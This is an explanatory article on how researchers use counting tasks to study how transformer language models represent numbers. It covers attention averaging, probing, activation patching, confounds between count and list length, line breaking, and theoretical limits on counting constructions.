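# Counting as a test case for how language models represent and use numbers internally

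## Counting tasks and the parts of a transformer they test

Counting tasks are short problems, such as finding the number of items in a list or letters in a word, that researchers use to study how language models represent numbers internally. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. For each input, it computes long vectors of real numbers, called activations, but it has no separate counter or variable labelled "number of items". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from a trained model's activations and weights, what computation the model carries out. Counting is useful for this research because the experimenter knows the right number for every input and can look for it in the activations.

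Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a part that moves information between positions in the text and a part that works on each position separately. A short prompt can show what these parts do.

### One prompt on its way through the network

Take the prompt "How many items are inside the brackets? [apple, cherry, bus]". The question comes from Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, who put it to seven chat models with lists of three to fifteen items. (Their lists have spaces where this one has commas, and their prompt adds an instruction to return only one integer.)

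A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The example is about fifteen tokens long. Each token is represented by an integer, its index in the vocabulary, so the input doesn't explicitly encode that "apple" has five letters or names a fruit. Common words are usually one token each, but rare words and random strings are split into several, so a list can have many more tokens than items.

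The network then looks up each token's vector in a learned table called the embedding. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The stream at "bus" starts with information about that token and can pick up information from earlier in the prompt at each layer, such as that the word is inside brackets, that it follows a question about quantity, and perhaps that it is the third item. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller models in the counting literature, does this over 16 layers.

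Attention heads do the moving between positions. A head at position $\ell$ computes a score for each position $m$ up to and including its own. The score is the dot product of a "query" vector made from the residual stream at $\ell$ and a "key" vector made from the residual stream at $m$, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores $s_{\ell m}$ into weights, and the head outputs the weighted mixture of "value" vectors $v_m$, which it also makes from the residual stream:

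$$a_{\ell m} = \frac{e^{s_{\ell m}}}{\sum_{j \le \ell} e^{s_{\ell j}}}, \qquad \text{output}_\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} a_{\ell m}\, v_m .$$

Because $m \le \ell$, information only flows forward. The vector at "apple" can contain information about the question, which comes before it, but not about "cherry", which comes after. The order of the question and the list in a prompt therefore affects what the network can compute at each item. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) uses both orders. When the list comes first, the network processes the items without any information about the question, including that a count will be needed.

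An attention head's weights are positive and sum to one, so the head averages value vectors instead of adding them, which makes counting harder. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt spreads its weight evenly over the items and puts none anywhere else, and suppose every item's value vector has a 1 in the same coordinate. The head's output in that coordinate is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = 1$ with three items and $12 \times \tfrac1{12} = 1$ with twelve, whereas a sum would give 3 and 12. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) describes this problem in small transformers trained to count. A direction shared by all tokens has weight one after mixing whatever the input, so it carries no information about the count. A head can still use averages to count if it puts some weight on a token that is not an item, because the share left for the items then depends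 on how many there are.

After the attention heads comes the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron). In its simplest form, the one in Behrens and colleagues' networks, it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 ,$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, the $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Large models use smoother relatives of the same function. The replacement of negatives is what lets the block do more than rescale and rotate: it can respond only when some quantity passes a threshold, for example. But it applies the same function to each position separately and has no access to the others. Anything about "apple" that ends up in the vector at "bus" got there through an attention head.

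After the final layer, the output head, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the vector at the last position to give each token a score, called its logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and under greedy decoding, which most counting studies use, the model emits the most probable token, which here should be "3". Because the output head uses only the vector at the last position, the three items scattered over the prompt can affect the answer only if attention heads have moved information about them there. With longer lists, the answer can span more than one token. The Qwen 2.5 models write 11 as "1" followed by "1", so an error in the second digit alone can make the count wrong.

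### The tasks

Several problems go by the name of counting, and they put the difficulty in different places.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last line break | a line that so far reads "a new nation, conceived" | 23 |
| Repetitions of one word | "apple" written ten times | 10 |
| Length of a list | [the quick brown fox] | 4 |
| Members of a category among distractors | the fruits in [apple, cherry, bus] | 2 |
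| Letters in a word | the i's in "distribution" | 3 |
| Histogram: how often each token occurs | A, B, D, D, B, B | 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 |

The simplest counting task is to count repetitions of a single item. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses long strings of one repeated symbol. Dai and Fan point out that each symbol adds one to the total, but the total is not written anywhere in the input for a model to look up. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses ten copies of a word and checks that they make exactly ten tokens, which rules out one trivial source of error. In another version, "banana" replaces one "apple", so the correct answer is 9 and a model that only measures the length of the list gets it wrong.

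The items in the list-length task differ, but the differences don't affect the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore keep the question fixed and fill the brackets with common words, rare words, words from one foreign language, words in mixed scripts, or random strings that take about four times as many tokens per item. If the difficulty came from the number of tokens rather than the number of items, the random strings should be the hardest.

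Counting the items of one category among distractors again requires the model to tell items apart. Before "cherry" can add one to the number of fruits, some part of the network has to represent a cherry as a fruit and a bus as something else. Hasani and colleagues use a milder form of this task, in which one list contains several kinds of item and the question is about either a single kind or all of them together. Dai and Fan include a version with digits, where the model has to count the cells of a grid that contain a target digit.

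In both character tasks, the units being counted do not line up with tokens. For the letter task, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, use prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", which a model can complete correctly only if its vector for a token contains some information about spelling. The line task requires only the length of each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, define the character count at a token as the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the token itself. Because tokens vary in length, this count grows by uneven steps.

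Unlike the other tasks, the histogram task requires an output at every position. The network must give the number of times the token at that position occurs in the whole sequence. To do this, it has to compare each token with all the others and add up the matches. Behrens and colleagues chose the task because it needs both operations and hardly anything else.

### What "toy" can mean

People call nearly all of this work "toy", but it includes quite different kinds of experiments, and evidence from one kind does not automatically apply to another.

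Some researchers train small networks only to count. Behrens and colleagues use networks with one single-head attention layer followed by one MLP. In the main experiment, the sequences are ten tokens long and come from an alphabet of 32, and training runs for 500 rounds with 10,000 new sequences in each. A model this small can be analyzed completely. Behrens and colleagues choose weights by hand, prove that these weights solve the histogram task perfectly, and then compare the trained networks with this construction. Because the networks never had to learn English or use their vectors for anything but counting, their solutions are rather weak evidence of what a commercial language model does, though they are good evidence of what the architecture permits.

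A much larger group of studies gives artificial prompts to pretrained models. These models have billions of weights trained on ordinary text, and only the problem is made up. This makes it easy to control every variable. Ait Hou and colleagues generate 1,300 prompts, twenty for each combination of list length and item type, and give every model the same ones. Datta and colleagues balance 10,000 prompts so that the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, which stops a model from scoring well by favouring one of them. One doubt about this setting is whether the task matters, since hardly any training text contains a list like ten apples in a row followed by its total. Ait Hou and colleagues address this with a small extra test in which they present the same lists as the arguments of a software tool and have the model state how many arguments it will pass, which is closer to something a deployed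 model has to get right.

The line task belongs to a third setting, in which the counting problem arises naturally in the text a model learns from. Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs to estimate how many characters the line already holds, how many it may hold, and how long the next word is. The prompt doesn't ask for a count and the output doesn't contain one, so the only visible result is where the model puts the line break. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. They build their test texts by stripping the line breaks out of ordinary prose and putting them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so that the right count is available for every token. They suspect that the structure they find inside the model is so clear because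 the model is good at the task. If so, a prompt that pretraining has given a model little reason to handle well may show a messier mechanism that is not necessarily typical of the model.

### The researchers' instruments

Five techniques recur in all of these settings, though analyzing the smallest networks often doesn't require them. The first three read the activations without changing them.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from activations. The simplest kind is a single matrix $W$, which is multiplied by an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ to give $\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ corresponds to a possible count, and the largest entry is the prediction. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether models that take video as input can count repeated actions, uses such a probe to distinguish the counts from 1 to 20 after training on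 1,000 labelled clips. The probe takes as input the same vector that the model's output head uses to produce the answer. Unlike the output head, the probe was fitted by the researchers to the count, so its success shows that the number is present in the vector but not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens ranks the tokens a model would predict if it ended at an intermediate layer, and it requires no training. Researchers take the residual stream at that layer, apply the normalisation that the model applies before its output head, and multiply by $W_U$. Venkatesh applies the lens before a layer's attention heads, after them, and after the MLP block, and can then attribute a change in the top-ranked digit to the heads or the MLP block.

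Researchers find features through sparse dictionary learning. They train a large set of directions so that a sum of only a few of them approximates any given activation vector, then inspect the inputs on which each direction is active. A direction is called a feature if those inputs have something recognisable in common. For example, one feature might be active on names of fruit and little else. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues use for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million features.

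Researchers can also test what a part contributes by ablating it: they remove a head, an MLP block or a set of directions from the computation and observe what the model can no longer do. The simplest method sets the activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to replace them with their average over a dataset, since zero is not a special value for the network.

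Activation patching replaces activations with ones from another input. For example, a researcher could run the model on a list of five items and save the residual stream at the last item in some layer, then run it on the example prompt [apple, cherry, bus] and overwrite the vector at "bus" in that layer with the saved one. If the answer moves from 3 towards 5, the saved vector contained something that affects the count. Researchers can also patch a single head or MLP block, and they commonly repeat the patch across all layers and positions. The choice of prompts matters a lot because a patch can only reveal parts that deal with the difference between them. Datta and colleagues therefore use several kinds of pairs. Some change the word, from the a's in "apple" to the a's in "ada", some change the letter, from the a's to the p's in "apple", and others change both.

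## Why counting makes a controlled experiment, and what a model must track

Probes, ablation and patching all compare what a network computes with what the researcher thinks it should compute. For most language model tasks, such as translation, it is hard to say which intermediate quantities the model should have computed halfway through, let alone what their values should be. This is easy when the task is counting the fruit in a list, which is the main reason to study counting even though few people need a language model for it.

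### Four properties of the task

In a counting task, the researcher knows the right answer at every position. For the number of fruits in [apple, cherry, bus], it is 1 after "apple", 2 after "cherry" and still 2 after "bus", and the program that generates the list can attach these labels to the tokens. Researchers can therefore train and test a probe in the middle of a list as well as at the end of the prompt. They can also score answers strictly. Dai and Fan accept only the exact number, and they calculate that a model that roughly estimated the list's length and picked with equal probability among four candidate numbers would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being right at more than half of 49 list lengths.

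Exact labels also help to explain wrong answers. Venkatesh calls repeated-word counting a "tractable test case" for distinguishing whether a model never computed the right number or computed it and lost it before the output. The first failure calls for better training or a different architecture, while the second calls for finding the part of the network that interferes.

A researcher can change the count in a prompt by exactly one. Replacing "cherry" with "lamp" lowers the number of fruits from 2 to 1 and keeps the list the same length. Adding another fruit raises both the count and the length by one. Activation patching needs pairs of prompts like these, which differ in very little besides the quantity of interest. The swap is cleaner because it leaves every later token in place (provided the two words take the same number of tokens), whereas an insertion shifts them. Gurnee and colleagues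 can rewrap the same paragraph at any width, and they give this ease of changing the input by program as one reason to study line breaking. Many other properties of text, such as sarcasm, have no obvious smallest step.

In its simplest form, counting also requires no knowledge about the items being counted. A model may give the wrong date for a battle because the date was not in its training data, but a missing fact can't explain a wrong count of forty copies of the letter a. The model still needs to have learned the number words and what "how many" means, and tasks that involve categories or spelling require some knowledge about the items too.

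Finally, no single token records the total. A model can answer many questions about a text by copying from the right place, but to count the items in a list it must take in the whole list. If researchers find a number inside the model that rises and falls with the length of the list, the model must have combined information from many positions. This need not hold if the list is numbered or the model writes out a tally before it replies, because the last label or tally entry then gives the total.

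*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) treats counting as a possible building block for more complex functions. The paper assumes that a real building block shouldn't take much computation, so its experiments use transformers of only one, two and four layers.

### The quantities a solution needs

The four properties make it likely that a number found in the activations is one the model computed. They don't show which quantity it represents, because several quantities change together as a model reads a list, and a task usually needs more than one of them. The table gives their values in two examples. The second comes from the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which Gurnee and colleagues use to illustrate text wrapped at 40 characters.

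| Quantity | Meaning | Fruits in [apple, cherry, bus] | Line so far: "dedicated to the proposition that all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | what adds to the count | item | character |
| Match decision | whether an item is of the kind being counted | yes, yes, no | not needed |
| Running count | matches up to a given position | 1, 2, 2 | 9, 12, 16, 28, 33, 37 at the ends of the words |
| Total | matches in the whole input | 2 | not needed |
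| Position or length | place in the list, or number of items of any kind | 1, 2, 3 | sixth word of the line |
| Limit | number that the count may not exceed | none | 40 |
| Amount remaining | limit minus running count | none | 3 |
| Output | number word, or another token that depends on the count | "2" | line break |

In category counting, everything starts from the match decisions. Write $m_i = 1$ if item $i$ is a fruit and $m_i = 0$ if it isn't. Then the running count at item $i$ and the total for $n$ items are

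$$c_i = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_i, \qquad \text{total} = c_n .$$

Each $m_i$ depends on the kind named in the question and on the item's meaning. The total depends on all the $m_i$, and the number word depends on the total. The running count is optional, because a network could collect the match decisions at the end of the prompt and add them up there, without a subtotal at "cherry". So if a probe finds no running count in the middle of a list, that isn't evidence that the model can't count.

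When the task is to find the length of a list, every $m_i$ is 1, so the running count equals the item's place in the list. The model still has to find where one item ends and the next begins. A model could also avoid counting by subtracting the opening bracket's position from the closing bracket's. If every item is one token and nothing separates the items, this difference equals the length plus a constant.

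A model can give the correct length of a list and still fail to retrieve an item by its position. *The Position Curse* (2026) examines how badly language models do at this kind of retrieval, especially near the end of a list, and uses length counting as a control. On sequences of up to 20 items, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters gave the right length in 78%, 96% and 100% of trials. So at least in the two larger models, a general inability to determine the list's length can't explain the retrieval failures.

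Line breaking has two branches that meet only at the end. On one branch, the lengths of the tokens add up to the running count $c$, which starts again from zero at each line break. Earlier lines supply the limit $W$, and the amount remaining is $W - c$. On the other branch, the model predicts the next word, and the length $w$ of that word (with the space before it) depends on the prediction. The line should break if

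$$w > W - c .$$

In the example, the line has 37 characters and room for 3 more. The next word, "men", has three letters but needs four characters with the space before it, so it goes on the next line.

The limit is hard to track because the text never states it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that each line break gives a lower bound on the limit, since the last word fit, and an upper bound, since the next word didn't. The three lines before the example are "Four score and seven years ago our", "fathers brought forth on this continent," and "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and". The second is exactly 40 characters long, so the limit is at least 40. The first would have been 42 characters long with "fathers" on it, so the limit is below 42. That leaves 40 and 41, and "men" would fit only at 41, so even a perfect counter could not be sure whether to write "men" or break the line. Gurnee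 and colleagues leave open how well the model combines such bounds.

The running count in this task is also a different kind of position from those that transformers usually receive as input. *Contextual Counting* (2024), which has small transformers count within regions of a sequence, distinguishes global position (the 300th token of the text) and relative position (five tokens back) from contextual position, which only has a meaning within the problem. The number of characters since the last line break is a contextual position, and a model can't read it off the token's index in the prompt.

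Even if a table like this one analyzes the task correctly, it is still a set of guesses about what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues began by training probes for quantities they expected to find, including one that combined the current token position with the line width, and made little progress. They hadn't thought to separate the width from the character count, or expected the width to appear only at the line-break tokens. They found the right quantities only after sparse dictionary learning had turned up features for each. Researchers who rely on probes alone don't have this way to correct their guesses, so when a probe fails, they may only have tested for the wrong variable.

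### When count, length and position coincide

A successful probe can also be misleading. If a list consists of one word repeated $n$ times, the word's count and the list's length are both $n$. If the word is one token, the list also has $n$ tokens, and if the wording around the list is fixed, the position of its last token is $n$ plus a constant. We can't distinguish these quantities using probe results on such lists.

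Suppose that a model's vector contained the length $L$ and no information at all about matches. A linear probe trained on repeated-word lists would learn $\hat y = L$, and its predictions of the count would be perfect. Researchers usually report the quality of such a probe as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the true count, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average count. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average. The length probe would score 1.

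This worry applies to an experiment by Venkatesh, who trains probes on thirteen prompts with 3 to 15 copies of a word and finds an $R^2$ above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding in Llama-3.2-1B. The count equals the list's length in these prompts, and also in a second set that asks how many words are in a list of different words. The high $R^2$ shows that the model's vectors contain something that grows with the list, but not that the model has checked any item against the question.

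The remedy is to vary the count and the length independently. Four short lists, each paired with the question "How many times does 'apple' appear?", show how this works.

| List | Count | Length | Share of apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, bus, apple | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| apple, apple, apple | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| apple, bus, bus, bus, apple | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| apple, bus, apple, bus, apple | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

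Applied to these lists, the probe that learned $\hat y = L$ predicts 3, 3, 5 and 5, which is right only for the second list. Retraining it doesn't help, because each length occurs once with a count of 2 and once with a count of 3. The best prediction from length alone is therefore always 2.5, and $R^2$ is 0. A probe that reads the count predicts 2, 3, 2 and 3. The share of apples doesn't determine the count either, since the first list has a larger share than the fourth but a smaller count. All four lists begin and end with "apple", so the first or last word doesn't reveal the count. The running count can also differ from an item's position within a list. In the fourth list, the count goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 while the position goes from 1 to 5.

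A real experiment needs many more lists, with the apples in shuffled positions. The vectors have thousands of coordinates, so with only four examples a linear probe could fit any labels.

Dai and Fan run an experiment of this kind on six open-weight models, with a target that appears $k$ times in a sequence of length $L$. They find separate directions for $k$ and $L$, but probes trained on identical items do not carry over to the mixed sequences. This would happen if the probes had partly relied on length or position, but also if the model encoded the count differently in mixed sequences.

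The same ambiguity affects a model's answers. When Venkatesh replaces one of ten apples with a banana, Qwen2.5-3B still answers 10, the length of the list. Its correct answer for ten apples is therefore weak evidence that it was counting apples. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also gets ten apples right, but it answers 8 after the same replacement. That is neither the number of apples (9) nor the length of the list, so counting the banana as an apple can't fully explain both models' answers.

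Absolute position is easier to control for, because adding text before the question shifts every token of the list without changing the list. Dai and Fan gave one commercially served model 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of neutral instructions before the task, and every reply stayed the same, including the first mistake. That model evidently doesn't derive its answer from the token's index in the prompt. A probe could still use that index if its training prompts all had the same opening.

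It would be wrong to treat length only as a nuisance, however, since a model may need it to compute the count. Attention heads average, so on their own they preserve ratios and lose counts. The strings "10" and "1100" in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), for example, contain ones and zeros in the same ratio but in different numbers. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives the general case: a transformer layer without positional information has the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice. With the length, the problem becomes solvable, because a count is a share times a length:

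$$0.6 \times 5 = 3 .$$

If a model counts in this way, an ablation that removes the length also destroys the count. This would show that the model uses the length, but not that it substitutes length for count.

Line breaking has a similar problem. If all the lines in a dataset had a width of 50, the amount remaining would always be 50 minus the running count, and a probe for one would also work for the other. Gurnee and colleagues use 28 widths, which prevents this because the same running count occurs with many different amounts remaining.

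### Tokens and separators

Two features of how a list is written can also pass for the count. One is the number of tokens. Using longer words doesn't remove it if every item takes two tokens, because the token number is then exactly $2n$ and still tracks the count. The number of tokens per item has to differ between lists. Ait Hou and colleagues also use items of more than one word for one model, Qwen 2.5-32B, to see whether it reports the number of items or the number of chunks between spaces. (Its wrong answers fit neither number particularly well, and most of the evidence on tokenization speaks against it as the main cause of errors in this task.)

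The other feature is the number of separators. Three items have two commas between them, so a model could count commas and add one. Dai and Fan note that Hasani and colleagues found an internal counter that relies partly on separators. In a mixed list, the number of commas depends on the list's length, not on the number of apples, so the four lists above separate the apple count from the comma count, but not the length from the comma count.

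Removing the commas from a list can change a model's answer. In Venkatesh's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 for ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces but gets the right answer with commas. For ten different words, Llama-3.2-1B is right with spaces but answers 14 with commas. Dai and Fan find that Claude Sonnet 5 counts the letter a reliably up to 89 items with commas, but only up to 19 with section signs. Token count doesn't explain such differences. Across 16 models and 11 list formats, tokens per item account for about 1% of the variation within a model (on a logarithmic scale). A finding about "counting ten items" may hold for only one format, and an experiment with a single format can't rule this out.

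Tokenization also matters for the answer. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* gives each number word its own token so that the models don't also have to learn to write a number as several tokens. Researchers who use pretrained models can't change the tokenizer, so their only option is to use numbers that it encodes as single tokens.

### Artificial and natural tasks

Researchers disagree about whether a good test task should resemble ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues recommend tasks that occur naturally in pretraining data over tasks that seem natural to human investigators, because they expect models to have cleaner mechanisms for tasks they perform consistently well. They cite Michaud and colleagues, who grouped the predictions of a model with only 70 million parameters by skill and found that predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of the 400 largest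 groups. This supports the claim that the skill is common and learned early. The idea that good performance comes with a clean mechanism is a conjecture based mostly on one very clear case.

Dai and Fan choose the opposite kind of task, counting identical items, because they don't want the text to help the model. A model that reasons in writing can still note a subtotal such as "40 so far", but it can't recognize the item where it stopped, as it could if the items differed. Dai and Fan concede that the task is "an artificial test" and measures only one kind of internal state.

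Identical items give the researcher nearly complete control. The list can have any length, nothing about the items is hard to understand, and the answer is a number, so an error has a size and a direction. But the design makes count, length and position the same, and it removes the need to decide whether each item matches, which is half of what people usually mean by counting. The repetition may also trigger odd behaviour unrelated to counting. Dai and Fan partly answer this last objection. In their mixed sequences, the six models gave the right count only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well with identical items, so long runs of one token can't be the only source of difficulty.

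Line breaking lets researchers study something that a model does well in ordinary use, but it makes the right behaviour and the cause of an error harder to identify. The limit may be ambiguous, as it was with "men". A misplaced line break can result from a wrong guess about the next word even if the character count is perfect. The output also shows only whether the count fell above or below a threshold. A model that puts the count at 37 and one that puts it at 39 both break the line before "men", so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

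More recent work suggests that the two approaches can reveal the same mechanism. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, started with an artificial prompt, "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", which they gave to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with different target lengths and final words. Because the prompt states the target length explicitly, they could change it while keeping everything else the same. For activation patching, they used pairs of prompts that specified the same final word but different target lengths, and kept only pairs for which the model's sentences began with the same words. They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its target length.

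They then removed the stated limit and used prompts with several random strings of equal length, so the model had to infer the length of the next one. The same heads compare the current position with the inferred length, and the geometry of the vectors matches what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for line breaking. They also searched ordinary text and found uses of these heads, for example near the end of tweets quoted in news articles and in the layout of plain-text tables.

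This result weakens the case against artificial prompts, since one of them led to a mechanism that the model also uses on natural text. It isn't an independent check, because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies and knew what they had found in Claude. The result also fits their original argument better than it may seem, because Llama-3.1-70B does the sentence task well, with almost no errors for targets under 11 words, and people do ask for word limits. It mainly supports choosing a task that the model is good at, whether or not the prompt looks like ordinary text.

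When models do a task badly, we have less reason to be confident that the findings carry over. Ait Hou and colleagues put some of their lists into a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, a more natural setting than brackets. Gemma 2-27B still did better on even lengths than on odd ones. Qwen 2.5-32B got nearly all the even lengths right in brackets, but only 13% of them in the paragraph.

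## Ways a transformer can compute a count

Line breaking and list counting both need a step that turns many separate positions into one number, but the attention heads that have to do this only average. Suppose a head gives every item in a list the same weight, and each item's value vector has the match decision in one coordinate, 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. With 3 apples among 10 items and with 6 among 20, the head's output in that coordinate is

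$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.3, \qquad 6 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 0.3 .$$

No later part of the network can tell the two lists apart from this coordinate alone, however large its MLP blocks are.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* contains a clear example of this failure. Small transformers read a string of 50 identical letters and had to output the running count at every position. Without positional embeddings, they were right 2% of the time, even at the lengths they were trained on. The attention average was the same at every position, so the network had to give the same answer everywhere, which was correct at one position in 50. Rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys, did no better. They change only the attention weights, and every weighted average of identical vectors is the same. Adding position embeddings to the input vectors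 raised accuracy to 100%.

### A fixed token as a reference

A head can get around the problem if the input always contains exactly one token of some special kind. Many models put a start token at the beginning of every input, and this will do. Let the head give the start token the same score $s$ as each of the $k$ matches, and give everything else a score so low that its weight is negligible. The softmax then gives the start token the weight

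$$a = \frac{e^s}{k e^s + e^s} = \frac{1}{k+1} .$$

If the start token's value vector has a 1 in a coordinate where all other value vectors have a 0, the head's output $a$ in that coordinate is $1/(k+1)$. This is 1/4 for the list with 3 apples and 1/7 for the list with 6. An MLP block can recover the count by computing $k = 1/a - 1$.

The items that don't match are never quite negligible. If there are $n$ items and each non-matching one has a score $T$ below that of a match, the weight is

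$$a = \frac{1}{k + 1 + (n-k)e^{-T}},$$

and the MLP block recovers $k + (n-k)e^{-T}$. This rounds to the right number only if the extra term is below one half, so $T$ has to exceed $\ln(2(n-k))$. For a thousand non-matching items that is about 7.6, and it grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* gives a variant called CountAttend that needs no start token. The task is to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence, so the last token always matches itself. A positional embedding marks the last position, which receives an attention weight of $1/k$, where $k$ is the count including the last token.

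Both versions have the same weakness, which is that neighbouring counts get closer together as they grow:

$$\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2} = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)} .$$

At $k = 5$ the gap is 1/42, or about 0.024. At $k = 50$ it is 1/2652, or about 0.0004, which is some sixty times smaller. An error of 0.001 in the coordinate does no harm at 5 but shifts the result by two or three at 50. Such errors can come from non-matching items, from other information in the residual stream that overlaps with the coordinate, or from rounding. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent values near 1/51 only in steps of about 0.00012. The counts 50 and 51 are three steps apart in this format, and from about 180 on, neighbouring counts start to round to the same value. (A network could get around this by spreading the value over several coordinates, so this isn't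 a hard ceiling.)

The MLP block must also be steep to turn each of these gaps into a difference of one. Its slope is about 42 near a count of 5 and about 2,650 near 50. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* states that an MLP block with ReLU needs a width proportional to the context length $n$ to invert the weight precisely enough. For exact values, this follows because the block's output, as a function of one number, consists of straight pieces, at most one more than it has hidden neurons, and no three of the points $(1/N, N)$ lie on a straight line. If the output only has to round to the right integer, fewer pieces are enough. The straight line through the points for $N = p$ and $N = q$ is off by at most $(\sqrt q - \sqrt p)^2$ between them, so a number of pieces proportional to $\sqrt n$ is enough. In both cases, a block of fixed width can count this way only up to some limit.

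### Running counters and parallel counts

People usually count by keeping a number in mind and adding one for each item they are counting. A recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and updates a state vector, can do the same. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, single-layer recurrent networks trained on counts up to 50 counted correctly up to 100. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba did much worse. The paper suggests that this may be because they use simpler state updates, which allow parallel training.

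A transformer needs many layers to compute the running count $c_i = c_{i-1} + m_i$ one item at a time. The position of item $i$ needs $c_{i-1}$ from the item before it, but each layer processes all positions at once, using the previous layer's output. If layer 5 writes a count at "apple", the next item can use it only in layer 6. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* that a chain of $L$ items has $L-1$ handoffs and therefore needs at least $L-1$ layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so it could count no more than 17 items this way.

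This limit applies only to that procedure. The head in the start-token construction collects all the matches in one layer. It can also produce running counts, because the same head works at every position and attends only to that position and earlier ones. For the fruits in [apple, cherry, bus], the start token's weight is 1/2 at "apple", 1/3 at "cherry" and 1/3 at "bus", and no position uses its neighbour's result. So a running count at every item of a list is not evidence that a pretrained model counts sequentially. A network could also use an intermediate method, adding up pairs of items in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, which takes four layers for 16 items.

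*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. RASP has a single operation, selector_width, for counting in parallel at every position. First, a "select" instruction compares each position with every position, including itself, and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition, such as having the same token. Then selector_width returns the number of marks for each position. For the letters of "hello", it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Programs for sorting and other tasks can use this operation.

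The notation leaves out what makes counting hard for a real network, such as the need for a reference token, the shrinking gaps and the steep MLP block. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* gives reason to doubt that counting is a basic operation, since its small transformers learned to count only with suitable positional embeddings and training formats.

### Vocabulary size and dimension

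CountAttend compares tokens in the attention head. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* also describes a "histogram" solution that makes the comparison after attention. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own coordinate, and the head averages over the whole sequence, so its output contains every token's share of the sequence. The MLP block then selects the share of the token being counted. If the sequence length is known, this share gives the count without the MLP block having to invert anything.

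The vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary for this to work exactly. If there are only two dimensions for three tokens A, B and C, the best one can do is to point their vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. In a sequence with three A's, two B's and two C's, projecting the sum onto A's vector gives

$$3 - \tfrac12 \times 2 - \tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$$

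instead of 3. The paper proves that if the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the dimension, there are always sequences for which the error is of order $\sqrt n$ or more. CountAttend avoids most of this interference, because the attention head only has to give identical tokens a clearly higher score than different ones. That is possible with a dimension of about the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

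The paper also has a limit for transformers of any depth, and its proof is instructive. Take two sequences that end in the same token. In one, $N$ copies of that token come before it, and in the other, $N$ copies of a different token. The right answers differ by $N$. But averaging reduces the $N$ copies to a single vector, so the network has to produce this difference from the distance between two embeddings. If all $m$ embeddings in $d$ dimensions have length at most $R$, the closest two are no further apart than

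$$\frac{2R}{m^{1/d} - 1},$$

and if they are close, the network must be very steep.

The paper presents this crowding as a central obstacle to counting with large vocabularies, but the formula adds little at the sizes of real language models. For 100,000 tokens and 2,000 dimensions, it gives a distance of about $346R$, even though two vectors of length at most $R$ can never be more than $2R$ apart. The formula improves on that limit only when $m$ exceeds $2^d$. The result still shows that steepness must grow with the count, which is true even for a vocabulary of two.

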